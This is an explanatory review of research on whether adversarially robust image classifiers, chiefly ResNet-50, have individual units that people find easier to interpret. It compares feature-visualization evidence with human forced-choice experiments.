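# Whether adversarially robust vision models have more interpretable units

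## Units, adversarial training and ways of judging interpretability

Adversarial training is a method for making image classifiers harder to fool. An ordinary classifier can label a photograph correctly, then mislabel it after someone alters the pixels by amounts too small to notice. Researchers call such images adversarial examples. Adversarial training generates them throughout training, always against the network in its current state, and teaches the network to classify them correctly. Networks trained this way resist attack better, and their internal workings also seem easier to understand. Researchers disagree about whether this is true of the networks' individual components.

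The disagreement shows up in a single pair of networks. ResNet-50 is a widely used 50-layer classifier, usually trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 categories. One copy can be trained on the unaltered photographs (the standard model) and another adversarially (the robust model). In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) adjusted the pixels of a starting image until a chosen component of each model responded as strongly as possible. The robust model produced easily recognisable patterns, while the standard model produced images that mean nothing to a human viewer. From these images, one would guess that the robust model has more understandable components.

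Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested that guess with human participants. They showed participants real photographs that strongly activate a component, then asked which of two new photographs would activate it more. Participants got about 80% right for both the robust and the standard ResNet-50. When the guide was synthesised images, participants did significantly better on the robust network, though real photographs remained the better guide for both.

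### What a unit is

A convolutional network passes an image through layers of small filters. Each filter slides across its input and computes a weighted sum of the values under it at each position. The output is a grid of numbers, called a channel, feature map or activation map, with large values where the filter's pattern is present and small values where it is absent. The first layer's filters take pixels as input, and later filters take the previous layer's channels, so a channel deep in the network can respond to complex patterns such as a texture or an animal's face.

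"Unit" can mean one position in such a grid (a neuron) or the whole channel. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, distinguish the two and use the channel for most of their images. The human experiments use the channel as well, and they boil its grid down to one number by taking the mean. For a channel $z$ with a grid of height $H$ and width $W$, the response to an image is

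$$a_z = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i,j} A_z[i,j],$$

where $A_z[i,j]$ is the value at position $(i,j)$.

The mean makes sense because the filter is the same everywhere, so an ear counts equally on the left and right of the picture. But it discards how the response is spread across the image. Near the end of a ResNet-50, the grid is typically 7 by 7, or 49 values. The mean is 1 if five of them equal 9.8 and the rest are zero, but also if all 49 equal 1. A strong response to one small patch can therefore get the same score as a faint response to the entire image, even though a person trying to work out what the unit responds to may find the first much easier to spot.

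The two sides of the dispute also chose their units differently. Engstrom and colleagues visualised units in the penultimate layer, whose values feed directly into the final classification, while Zimmermann and colleagues sampled units from layers throughout the network.

### Training on the worst nearby image

Standard training looks for the network weights $\theta$ that make the average error on the training images as small as possible:

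$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(\theta, x, y)\big].$$

Here $x$ is an image, $y$ its correct label, and $L$ the loss, a number that grows as the network gives less probability to the correct label. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set out the version that most later work uses. It inserts a second optimisation inside the first:

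$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The inner part attacks the network by searching, within a limit, for the change $\delta$ that raises the loss the most. The outer part then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked image. The network therefore has to classify the whole neighbourhood of each training image correctly, whereas standard training requires this only for the image itself.

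The limit $\varepsilon$ sets the size of the neighbourhood. With the L2 norm, the size of a change is $\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. A common setting for ImageNet is $\varepsilon = 3$, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. An image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 values, so an attacker who spreads the change evenly can move each by about 0.008, or two steps on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels, which is too little to notice. The same limit also allows the attacker to turn exactly three pixels from black to white and leave the rest unchanged. Mądry and colleagues mostly used the L∞ norm instead, which caps the change to each value and so rules out the three white pixels.

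Training with a larger $\varepsilon$ lowers accuracy on unaltered images. In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) trained and released ResNet-50s at nine L2 limits, and Zimmermann and colleagues cite that work for their robust model. On unaltered ImageNet photographs, the standard network reached 75.80% accuracy, compared with 73.16% at $\varepsilon = 0.5$, 62.83% at 3 and 56.13% at 5. The term "robust model" therefore covers networks that differ a good deal from one another. Other training choices matter too, since the robust ResNet-50 of Engstrom and colleagues, also trained at $\varepsilon = 3$, reached only 57.90% on unaltered images. Under attack, it reached 35.16%, compared with 0.13% for the standard network.

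No formula gives the worst $\delta$, so training approximates it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which here increases the loss despite its name. Each iteration computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which is how much the loss would rise for a small increase in each pixel's value, and takes a step of fixed length in that direction. If the total change exceeds $\varepsilon$, PGD shrinks it back to the limit (the "projection").

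In an example with a two-pixel image, both pixels start at 0.50, the change $\delta$ starts at zero, its length is limited to $\varepsilon = 0.10$, and each step has length 0.08. If the gradient is (3, 4), its length is 5, so the direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the first step gives $\delta$ = (0.048, 0.064). This has length 0.08, which is within the limit. If the gradient at the new point is (4, 3), the second step adds (0.064, 0.048), for a total of (0.112, 0.112), whose length is about 0.158. This is too long, so the projection multiplies it by 0.10/0.158, which leaves about (0.071, 0.071). The attacked image is (0.571, 0.571), and the network trains on it with the original label.

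In practice, the search starts from a small random change to the image. Engstrom and colleagues took seven steps of length 0.5, enough to get from the original image to the edge of a ball of radius 3. Salman and colleagues took three steps of length 2. Both procedures require several extra passes through the network before each weight update, so adversarial training takes much more computation than standard training.

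Mądry and colleagues tested whether such a short search could miss a much worse perturbation. They used two small datasets, one of handwritten digits and one of tiny photographs, and restarted PGD from 100,000 random points in the neighbourhood of individual test images. PGD found many different perturbations, but their losses were nearly the same, with no outliers. A rare, far worse perturbation could still exist in the neighbourhood, but the results suggest that an attacker who relies on gradients will have trouble finding one.

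The adversarial training objective constrains only the network's final output near each training image, so any effect on what a single channel responds to is a by-product.

### Two ways of showing what a unit responds to

The simpler way is to run a large collection of photographs through the network and keep those that activate the unit most. These are its natural exemplars, and researchers often show the least activating photographs beside them for contrast. If the top nine all contain stripes, the unit probably has something to do with stripes.

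The weakness of photographs as exemplars is that they show many features together. A unit that responds to feathers will have birds as its exemplars, as Zimmermann and colleagues point out, and photographs of birds also show beaks, claws and blue sky. The viewer can't tell from the photographs alone which feature the unit responds to.

Feature visualization is meant to avoid this problem by building an image from scratch. The procedure starts from random noise, computes how the unit's response would change with each pixel, adjusts all the pixels slightly to raise the response, and repeats this hundreds or thousands of times. This is gradient ascent, as in PGD, but it maximizes the unit's response instead of the loss and doesn't tightly limit how much the image can change. In principle, the resulting image contains only what makes the unit respond.

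On a standard network, the plain procedure produces noise and fine, meaningless patterns that nevertheless activate the unit strongly, as Olah and colleagues describe. They link these patterns to adversarial examples, and also to network operations that skip over positions in the grid and leave checkerboard traces in the gradient. To get a legible image, researchers add regularisers, which are constraints that push the image towards something more natural. One kind penalises fine detail, for instance by blurring the image at each step, but this also blurs real edges. Another requires the image to keep activating the unit when it is slightly shifted, rotated or rescaled. A third kind uses a separate model trained on photographs and allows only images that this model can produce.

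The well-known images in *Feature Visualization* took a lot of engineering. The paper ran 2,560 optimization steps on a re-encoded version of the image that separates coarse patterns from fine ones and removes the usual correlations between colours. At every step it padded the image by 16 pixels, shifted it by up to 16, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8. An optional term rewards a batch of images for differing from each other, so that the batch shows more than one trigger for a unit that has several.

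Robust networks do not need a regulariser to produce recognisable features. Engstrom and colleagues got them with 200 plain gradient steps, starting from noise or a random photograph. They think the resulting images are more faithful to the network as well as better looking, because once a regulariser has pushed an image towards what people find natural, it is hard to tell how much of the result came from the network.

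That worry still applies to standard networks. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) compared the leading methods on several modern architectures and found that most still gave repetitive patterns or stray artefacts. It proposes matching the activity caused by real images instead of maximising the response. The method adjusts the image until the activity it causes in earlier layers has the same statistical distribution as the activity caused by real images. For an inner unit, these are the image patches that activate it most. The results look much better, but their clarity comes partly from the real images used to make them.

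### Four claims that sound alike

Papers on robust networks often call them "more interpretable" or "more human-aligned". These terms can refer to at least four different claims, and readers can easily take evidence for one as evidence for another.

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) computed how strongly each pixel of an image affects the loss and displayed the result as a picture. The picture looked like static for standard networks, but for robust ones it followed edges and other features that a person would pick out, with no processing beyond clipping and rescaling. When they altered an image by following a robust network's gradient much further than any attack in training (an L2 distance of 40, where training had used 1), the image began to look like a member of another class. The paper treats the gradient experiments as exploratory.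 They measure how sensitive the whole network's output is to changes in one image and do not isolate what any single unit contributes.

The claim that synthesised images look recognisable is more relevant to whether units are interpretable, because each image corresponds to a particular unit. But it is still a judgement about a picture, and someone may find an image clear and be wrong about when the unit responds. Olah and colleagues describe a unit in GoogLeNet, an older image classifier, that responds to cats' faces, foxes and car bodies. A crisp picture of a cat would accurately show something that activates this unit, but it would be a poor guide to how the unit responds to a street scene.

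Another claim is that the network's perception is human-like. This usually means perceptual alignment, in which the network responds to changes that people see as meaningful and not to changes that people ignore. Researchers can test this without examining the network's internals. In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025) searched for images that differ as much as possible from a reference image but produce nearly the same response in a chosen output unit, which stands for a category such as "cup". They then asked 25 people to sort the images into 12 categories. When the search maximised differences in pixels, images from a robust ResNet-50 ($\varepsilon = 3$) were easier to recognise than those from a standard one. The advantage shrank when the search maximised differences in deep-layer activity. So even for this claim, one must also ask at what level the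 perception is supposed to be human-like.

The fourth and last claim is that a person can predict what a unit will do. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) turned this claim into a forced-choice test in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. In the version with the most information, a participant sees nine images that activate a unit strongly and nine that activate it least. These reference images are either natural exemplars or feature visualizations. The participant then picks which of two new photographs activates the unit more. The share of correct answers, which would be 50% for guessing, is the unit's human interpretability score. The score doesn't measure the other three claims.

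The participant only has to judge which set of references a photograph belongs with, without naming the feature. The two photographs to choose between are always real, even when the references are synthetic, because the aim is to test whether people can predict the network's behaviour on the kind of input it actually gets. On GoogLeNet, participants scored 92% with natural exemplars and 82% with feature visualizations. When asked separately how intuitive they found the synthetic images, they disagreed widely.

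A unit can score well on this test even if its synthesised visualizations are unintelligible. For example, a channel in a standard ResNet-50 might have an unregularised synthesised image that is pure static, while its top photographs are all zebras, deckchairs and barcodes. Anyone shown those photographs would pick a striped shirt over a plain one, so the unit would score close to 100%. If adversarial training then turned the static into clean stripes, the score with natural exemplars could barely rise.

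## The case that adversarial training makes units more interpretable

Tsipras and colleagues support this view with an argument as well as gradient images. People don't notice small changes to the pixels of a photograph, and adversarial training makes a network ignore such changes too. The network can then rely only on features that survive them, and people are more likely to be able to see those features. If units encode the features that the network relies on, the units of a robust network should be easier to understand.

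### Why a robust network relies on different features

A premise of the argument is that standard networks rely heavily on features people can't see. Tsipras and colleagues constructed a toy problem that shows how this could happen. Each example has a label $y$ of −1 or +1. The first feature equals $y$ 95% of the time and $-y$ otherwise. Every other feature is drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and standard deviation 1, where $\eta$ is small, so each is only weakly correlated with the label.

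Suppose there are 10,000 of these weak features and $\eta = 0.04$. Each has the same sign as the label about 51.6% of the time. But their average has the right sign more than 99.99% of the time, because the noise cancels out. Training for accuracy alone therefore favours the average over the first feature, which is right at most 95% of the time.

An attacker who can shift every feature by up to 0.08 can make the average lean just as strongly towards the wrong label, so a classifier that uses the average is wrong more than 99.99% of the time. The first feature hardly changes, since its two possible values are −1 and +1. Tsipras and colleagues prove that, in this problem, any classifier that gets 99% right on unaltered examples gets at most 19% right under attack. Adversarial training of a linear classifier produces one that gets 95% right with or without the attack.

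Real data gave a similar result. A standard linear classifier that told handwritten 5s from 7s put weight even on pixels with little relation to the label, while a robust one ignored the pixels least related to it.

So robust training can change which features a classifier uses. To infer that people will recognise the remaining features, we also have to assume that the attack covers only changes that people ignore, and a limit on the size of a change doesn't guarantee this. In *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, a review of research on adversarial robustness, Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) point out that a change with a small L2 norm can alter what an image depicts. A network that resists every change of that size will ignore this one too, and so make a mistake that no person would. They still judge that robust networks seem closer to human perception than standard ones.

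### Gradients that follow visible features

If the argument is right, a robust network's gradient should pick out visible features. The gradient pictures fit this prediction, and so do the images of other classes that Tsipras and colleagues made by following the gradient a long way. Networks trained under either an L2 or an L∞ limit produced such images, while standard networks produced only noisy copies of the original. Blending the original with the final image gave a smooth, plausible sequence from one class to the other. Such sequences had previously come mostly from generative models, which learn to produce images, or from methods designed for the purpose. If the robust classifiers had relied mainly on invisible patterns, following their gradients should have added those patterns instead.

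Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) explain part of this mathematically in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*. They studied the sparsity of the gradient pictures, also called saliency maps. In many robust networks, most pixels in these maps have a gradient near zero and a few stand out.

A first approximation shows why this could happen. A small change $\delta$ to an image changes the network's output $f$ by about $\nabla f \cdot \delta$. The most that an attacker can achieve within each kind of limit is then

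$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \nabla f \cdot \delta = \varepsilon \|\nabla f\|_1, \qquad \max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon} \nabla f \cdot \delta = \varepsilon \|\nabla f\|_2,$$

where $\|\nabla f\|_1$ is the sum of the gradient's absolute values. Take an image with two pixels. If the gradient is (3, 4), an L∞ attacker can change the output by $7\varepsilon$. If it is (5, 0), the attacker can achieve only $5\varepsilon$. Training against L∞ attacks therefore favours the gradient that is concentrated in one pixel. An L2 attacker achieves $5\varepsilon$ in both cases, so training against L2 attacks has no such preference.

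Lunk and colleagues prove a rigorous version for networks with a single hidden layer, two classes and a close variant of adversarial training. As the dataset and the network grow and the attack limit shrinks at suitable rates, training selects, from among the most accurate classifiers, one that minimises the average size of the gradient plus a penalty on the function's complexity. Under L∞ attacks, the gradient's size is its L1 norm, which is well known to favour sparse solutions.

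Their experiments suggest that the effect extends to deep networks. They measured gradients in an 18-layer ResNet trained on small photographs and in ImageNet ResNet-50s that Salman and colleagues released. Networks trained against attacks with larger L∞ limits had gradients with smaller L1 norms and more values near zero. These gradients were also more concentrated by a measure that ignores their overall size. When they trained the 18-layer network against L2 attacks instead, this concentration fell slightly.

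The best-known pictures of robust units come from networks trained against L2 attacks, so the last result suggests that sparsity is unlikely to be the reason those pictures are recognisable. A tidy gradient is also weaker evidence of meaning than it may seem. Lunk and colleagues computed the gradients for "goldfish" and "tennis ball" on a photograph of a hummingbird. The robust networks again gave sparser, more structured pictures than the standard one, although the photograph contained neither object.

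### Recovering an image from the penultimate layer

Engstrom and colleagues extended the argument from the gradient to the network's internal representation. They describe adversarial training as a way to impose a prior, meaning an assumption built into learning about what kind of solution is desirable. Convolutional networks already have one prior, since their sliding filters treat a pattern in much the same way wherever it appears. Adversarial training adds another by requiring the network to ignore a chosen set of changes that people also ignore. On this view, a robust network is desirable both for security and because it will tend to use features closer to those that people use.

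They tested this on the representation $R(x)$, the list of values in the penultimate layer. For a ResNet-50 this list has 2,048 values, each the mean of one channel in the last convolutional layer. The test starts with two unrelated photographs, a source $x_1$ and a target $x_2$, and alters the source until its representation matches that of the target:

$$x_1' = x_1 + \arg\min_{\delta} \big\|R(x_1+\delta) - R(x_2)\big\|_2.$$

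If the representation records what is in an image, the altered source should look like the target. With a standard ResNet-50, the altered image usually still looked like the source, even though the network represented it almost exactly as it represented the target. With a robust ResNet-50, the altered image resembled the target, and this held for different sources.

Engstrom and colleagues limited how far the source could move, to test whether the robust network merely resists small changes and so forces the search to make large ones. For the standard network, a small movement brought the source close to the target's representation. For the robust network, the search could not get close until the limit was much larger than the $\varepsilon$ used in training. Even under tight limits, when the match remained poor, some visible features of the target appeared in the image. They take this as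 a sign that two images may need similar content to have similar representations in a robust network, even beyond the small neighbourhoods covered by training.

The procedure also worked on images unlike those in the training set. The main experiments used Restricted ImageNet, which groups some ImageNet classes into nine broad categories such as dogs, birds and insects. From the robust network's representations, the procedure could recover images of objects outside these categories, and even structured random patterns. Engstrom and colleagues also took weighted averages of two photographs' representations and found images to match. These images changed gradually from one photograph to the other without looking like a double exposure.

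This is good evidence that the 2,048 values together preserve visible content. It says little about any one of them. Suppose someone replaced the representation with a rotated version, $QR(x)$, where $Q$ is a rotation in 2,048 dimensions. Each new value would be a mixture of the old ones, but all the distances would stay the same:

$$\|QR(x)-QR(x')\|_2 = \|R(x)-R(x')\|_2.$$

The search would therefore have the same solutions, however jumbled the individual values had become.

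### Maximising a single unit

The evidence about individual units comes from Engstrom and colleagues, who made feature visualizations without regularisers, each maximising one value in the representation. They give three reasons to think the recognisable images from the robust network reflect its units.

First, a given unit in the adversarially trained network consistently produced the same concept from several different starting images. With the standard network, the result often still resembled the starting image.

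They also compared the synthetic images with real ones. For two randomly chosen units of the robust network, they started the search from a plain grey image and set the result beside the three test photographs that activated the unit most and the three that activated it least. The concept in the synthetic image also appeared in the most activating photographs. This is the part of their evidence closest to the forced-choice test, since it connects the synthetic image to the unit's response to ordinary input. But they present it for only two units, both from the robust network, and the top photographs for a standard unit might have had just as much in common.

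The third reason is that the units could be used to edit images. Researchers altered each photograph to increase one unit's value until it exceeded every other value in the representation. This added stripes to one set of photographs and red limbs to another, while leaving the original content recognisable.

Standard networks are known to need regularisers, so a comparison that relied only on images made without them would be unfair. Engstrom and colleagues therefore also looked at regularised images from standard networks. They reproduced pictures of GoogLeNet's last layer from *Feature Visualization*, which had found little meaning in the units there. They also made new pictures from VGG16, an older convolutional network that they thought gave the best results among standard models. They still judged the robust network's images much easier to recognise. However, the robust network was a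 ResNet-50, so these comparisons change the architecture as well as the training. Their comparison between a standard and a robust ResNet-50 used no regulariser for either.

### Putting robust units in front of people

Researchers made all the judgements so far by looking at pictures. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues wrote in 2020 that claims about the human-like features of robust networks rested mostly on visualizations, and that they knew of no formal validation. They called for an extensive series of psychophysics experiments, which measure how people perceive things under controlled conditions.

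The following year, two groups showed units from robust networks to workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Both groups were using robust networks for other purposes because of the claim, and neither was trying to validate it.

Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, wanted to make a network's final decision simple enough to inspect. A ResNet-50 computes its score for each class as a weighted sum of all 2,048 penultimate units. Wong and colleagues left the units alone and fitted new weights, adding an "elastic net" penalty:

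$$\lambda \sum_i \Big[\tfrac{1-\alpha}{2}\,w_i^2 + \alpha |w_i|\Big].$$

The absolute-value term sets many weights to exactly zero, and the squared term makes units with similar behaviour enter the sum together. A larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer units. Using fewer units reduced ImageNet accuracy only slightly, from 74.03% to 72.24% for the standard network and from 61.23% to 59.99% for the robust one.

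They then tested whether people could predict the network's behaviour from its units. In each task, a worker saw feature visualizations of five units that contributed to one class, and the units' weights, but not the name of the class. The worker then chose which of three photographs best matched the visualizations. The correct answer was the photograph to which the network gave the highest probability for that class, regardless of its true class. The study covered 100 classes, with ten tasks per class for the original dense layer and ten for the sparse one. Five workers did each task.

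Workers chose correctly 63.02% of the time with the sparse layer and 35.61% with the dense one, where guessing would give 33.33%. They still got 57.33% right with the sparse layer when the correct photograph came from a different class, so they must have been picking up something about what the network responds to beyond the object's identity. This is the best evidence in the case so far that people can use pictures of robust units to predict what a network will do.

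Both conditions in Wong and colleagues' experiment used the same robust ResNet-50, trained with an L2 limit of 3. The 27-point difference is therefore an effect of the final layer, and it can't show that standard units would have served participants less well. Wong and colleagues chose to show robust units because they found visualizations of standard ones hard to parse, even with regularisers.

A separate study in the paper used a standard ResNet-50, but with real photographs. Workers saw three strongly activating photographs from each of two classes that shared a unit, and said whether all six had a visual pattern in common. They found a common pattern in 20% more cases with the sparse layer than with the dense one. The paper therefore tests people on synthetic images from a robust network and on photographs from a standard network, but never on the same kind of image from both networks.

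Elsewhere in the paper, Wong and colleagues compared the two networks directly, without human participants, by measuring how accurate each remained when every class could use only its ten most heavily weighted units. With sparse final layers, the standard network's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 72.24% to 69.78%, while the robust network's fell from 59.99% to 45.82%. On a smaller dataset with ten types of scene, the robust network lost 1.2 percentage points and the standard network lost none. At least on ImageNet, then, someone trying to follow the robust network's decisions would have to look at more units, which could offset some of the benefit if each unit were easier to understand.

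In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) used the units of a robust ResNet-50 to find "spurious" features, which tend to accompany an object without being part of it, such as the fingers in photographs of plasters. Finding these by hand would mean labeling enormous numbers of images. Based on evidence from Engstrom and colleagues, they assumed that each unit in the penultimate layer already detects some visible attribute, and asked people to label the units instead.

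For each of 232 ImageNet classes, the researchers selected the five units that contributed most to the class score on average, giving 1,160 class-unit pairs. Workers saw the five images that activated the unit most among those the network assigned to the class. They also saw heatmaps of where the unit responded in each image, and versions of the images altered to activate the unit more strongly. They then judged whether the unit was responding to the main object, a separate object or the background. By majority vote of five workers per pair, 160 pairs were spurious and 1,000 were "core" features of the object.

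The altered images could show what a unit responds to when photographs left this unclear. In one case, a unit's heatmap covered both a cougar and some wires in front of it. Increasing the unit's response changed the wires, so the unit was probably responding to them. Unregularised images from a standard network rarely make such distinctions clear.

In a follow-up study, Singla and Feizi checked whether the labels held for more images. For each of the 160 spurious pairs, they collected the 65 training images of the class that activated the unit most. They showed workers the top five and the bottom five of these, with heatmaps, and asked whether the heatmaps highlighted the same attribute in both groups. Most workers said yes for 152 of the 160 pairs, or 95%.

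That figure is weaker evidence that robust units have a clear meaning than it appears, because the task was easy. All ten images came from the same class, and even the bottom five were in the top 5% of that class. A unit that responded to water behind ducks and to something unrelated in photographs of kitchens would easily pass. The earlier figure of 1,000 core features doesn't measure clarity either. It counts attributes that workers thought were part of the object, but a unit that responds to the background can have a clear meaning too. The main study also labelled no units from a standard network, so there is no baseline for either figure.

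Singla and Feizi then tested standard networks, using the heatmaps from the robust units to decide where to add noise. In photographs of drakes, noise in spurious regions such as the water reduced a standard ResNet-50's accuracy by at least 41.5%, while noise in core regions such as the bird's head reduced it by at most 4.6%. The robust units were therefore useful for finding features that mattered to the standard network, but the result also suggests that standard networks depend on some of the same visible features. The experiment did not examine the standard networks' individual units, so it leaves open whether those units are harder to read.

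### How much of the network this covers

All the evidence about single units in these studies comes from the penultimate layer. A ResNet-50 has 22,720 convolutional channels, not counting those on its shortcut connections, so the 2,048 in this layer make up about 9%. Engstrom and colleagues visualised a small selection of them. Singla and Feizi covered fewer than 1,160, since some units counted towards several classes. They chose units for their importance to a class, which may favour those with an obvious connection to an object.

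The invariance argument is also most convincing at the penultimate layer. Class scores are weighted sums of that layer's units, so if a small attack greatly changed a heavily weighted unit, the scores would change too unless other units cancelled the effect. A channel thirty layers earlier is much less constrained, because it could react strongly to changes no person would notice and the network would still be robust if later layers filtered out the reaction.

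## The case that robust units are no easier to understand

The main evidence that robust units are no easier to understand is a forced-choice test by Zimmermann and colleagues, in which people did about equally well on the robust and the standard ResNet-50 when they had photographs to guide them. The comparison was part of a study of nine networks that mainly tested whether larger models and datasets make units easier to interpret. A larger network might be easier to interpret because it has more units to spread its features over, so each unit might represent fewer of them.

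### One trial

The nine strongly activating reference images appear in a block on the right of the screen, and the nine least activating ones appear in a block on the left. Two photographs, called query images, appear between the blocks. The participant has to decide which one goes better with the block on the right.

Suppose the right-hand block contains honeycombs, wire fences, a waffle and a crocodile's back, while the left-hand block contains snowfields, clear skies and a bathtub. The query images are a colander and a sand dune. A participant who notices the repeating pattern will pick the colander by clicking one of three numbers, which also records their confidence. A green frame then appears around the colander, or the frame is red after a wrong answer.

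Without finding the pattern on the right, a participant can get the answer by elimination if they notice that the dune belongs with the smooth, empty scenes on the left. The left-hand images can also be informative, because convolutional and normalization layers can output negative values. These images lower the unit's response, and they may have something in common too.

In the synthetic version, gradient ascent produces the nine images on the right, and gradient descent produces the nine on the left.

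To choose the photographs, Zimmermann and colleagues ranked the ImageNet training set by how strongly each image activated the unit. They used the top 180 images as references and the next 20 as queries, and did the same at the bottom of the ranking. They divided each set of 180 into nine groups of 20 by rank and took one image from each group for every trial, so that the references were about equally strong across trials. This gave 20 trials per unit, of which they used ten. Three people answered each trial, and the unit's score is the percentage of these 30 answers that were correct.

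All the photographs in a trial therefore come from the extremes. The strongly activating query image ranks between 181st and 200th out of about 1.28 million, in the top 0.02%. Zimmermann and colleagues chose such images to make the task as easy as possible.

### Networks, units and participants

The smallest of the nine networks was GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, and the largest was ConvNeXt-B, a much newer convolutional network with 89 million. WideResNet-50 and DenseNet-201 represented wider and deeper designs. ViT-B is a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and relates them to one another instead of sliding filters across it. Another ResNet-50 and another ViT-B were trained on 400 million image-caption pairs with CLIP, a method that teaches a network to match images with their captions. The last two networks were the standard and the robust ResNet-50. They are the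 only pair that isolates the effect of adversarial training, so everything the study shows about robust networks comes from one robust network.

The study does not give the $\varepsilon$ used to train that network, and the work it cites, by Salman and colleagues, covers nine L2 limits. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024), a follow-up by Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, confirms that the network was an L2 one but does not give $\varepsilon$ either. The study's nine networks ranged from about 60% to about 85% accuracy on ImageNet. That range probably excludes the network trained at $\varepsilon = 5$, whose accuracy was 56%, but fits those trained at 3 or less. The limit matters because a network trained at 0.5 would be a much weaker test of the claim than one trained at 3.

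Zimmermann and colleagues tested 84 units from each network, a number they chose using a power analysis. For each unit, they picked an eligible layer uniformly at random and then picked a unit within it. Drawing from all units at once would have favoured the later layers, which have more channels. In most of the convolutional networks, the eligible layers were the convolutional layers, the normalization layers that rescale their output, and the points where a skip connection adds a block's input back to its output. They excluded the first convolutional layer because its filters can be inspected directly.

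This procedure samples the parts of the network that the earlier evidence did not cover. But a ResNet-50 has more than a hundred layers of the eligible types, so a draw of 84 units takes, on average, less than one from each. The study therefore provides very little evidence about the penultimate layer, where the earlier evidence came from.

The participants were workers on Mechanical Turk from six English-speaking countries, each with at least 2,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 99%. They did at least five practice trials, then 40 real ones with five obvious trials mixed in to catch anyone who wasn't paying attention. Zimmermann and colleagues threw out the answers of workers who

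- got more than one of the five obvious trials wrong, or needed too many attempts at the practice trials
- spent less than 15 seconds on the instructions
- finished in under 135 seconds or took more than 2,500
- chose the same position on the screen in more than 90% of trials.

The researchers kept recruiting until 63 people had passed for each combination of network and reference image type. Each person completed 40 trials, which gave 2,520 answers per combination, or 30 for each of the 84 units.

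Of 133,310 answers, 76,000 passed these checks, and another 10,570 failed only because the worker had already taken part. Strict checks matter here because a person who clicks at random scores 50% on every network, and enough such people would make any two networks look alike. The ban on repeat participation also meant that different people judged the robust and the standard network. This adds some noise, though it shouldn't be large with 63 people per group.

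Zimmermann and colleagues published the answers as *ImageNet Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), or IMI, which covers 767 units. It records the choice, confidence rating and reaction time for each answer, and includes the images that participants saw. Answers that failed the checks are in a separate file.

### Results with photographs

With natural exemplars, all nine networks scored about 80%. Zimmermann and colleagues compared the ranks of the units' scores across all 36 pairs of networks, correcting for the number of comparisons because some differences would otherwise look real by chance. Most pairs did not differ significantly. The researchers concluded that no difference between the networks was large enough to matter in practice, and they count adversarial training among the choices that failed to help.

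On the project's web page, Zimmermann and colleagues stress that GoogLeNet, by then almost ten years old, was still more interpretable than the eight newer networks, including ConvNeXt and ViT.

For the robust network, this task directly tests the invariance argument. If the argument is right, people should more easily see what a robust unit's top photographs share, and so pick the right query image more often. The robust ResNet-50 showed no clear advantage. The experiment could have missed a small gain, but probably not one as large as the difference between the two networks' synthesised images.

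### Results with synthesised images

Comparing synthesised images across networks is harder, because researchers developed the standard methods mostly on GoogLeNet. Zimmermann and colleagues found that settings tuned for GoogLeNet didn't carry over to other networks. In extreme cases, the best settings differed between two units in the same layer. Any fixed settings would have favoured some networks over others.

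They started from the implementation behind *Feature Visualization* and adapted two settings to each unit: the number of optimization steps and the weight of the term that rewards variety within a batch of images. Optimization ran for at least 2,500 steps and stopped once the gradient was no longer shrinking. Because a high variety weight makes it harder to reach a strong response, they searched for the highest weight at which the synthesised images still activated the unit at least as strongly as any photograph in the dataset. They started with a weight of 1, multiplied it by ten until the activation was too weak, and then narrowed down the value in six further steps.

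The researchers left the two vision transformers out of this part of the study. The existing method for transformers adds large amounts of noise to the image, and its results were unintelligible without the noise. The researchers therefore thought the method was little better than a random search for images that happen to activate the unit.

That left seven networks. The robust ResNet-50 scored substantially and significantly higher than the standard one, and significantly higher than every other network except GoogLeNet. Engstrom and colleagues' evidence lacked this kind of comparison, in which the two networks shared an architecture and a visualization method, and participants had to make a prediction instead of giving an impression. The result supports their claim that robust networks produce more informative images. It also suggests that $\varepsilon$, whatever its value, was large enough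 to change the network in a way people could notice. GoogLeNet's score should be read with some caution, since the parts of the method that Zimmermann and colleagues didn't adapt had been developed on GoogLeNet.

Photographs still helped people far more than synthesised images did for every network, including the robust one. The study charts the averages without giving exact figures. In Zimmermann and colleagues' follow-up plot of the same data, the networks' averages with synthesised images ranged from roughly 55% to 75%. The robust ResNet-50 had one of the two highest averages, but even the top of that range is below the roughly 80% that people reached with photographs.

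Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that adversarial training might help in this condition because a robust network has fewer adversarial patterns for gradient ascent to land on, so the image is cleaner. If that is the whole explanation, adversarial training makes it easier to find a good picture of the unit, but the unit's response to photographs could still be as hard to predict as before.

Much of the case for robust units depends on how clear their images look, but participants' confidence ratings were a poor guide to whether they had understood a synthesised image. More confident participants were also more often right for almost every network when they saw photographs, but for two networks at most when they saw synthesised images.

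### Differences between units in the same network

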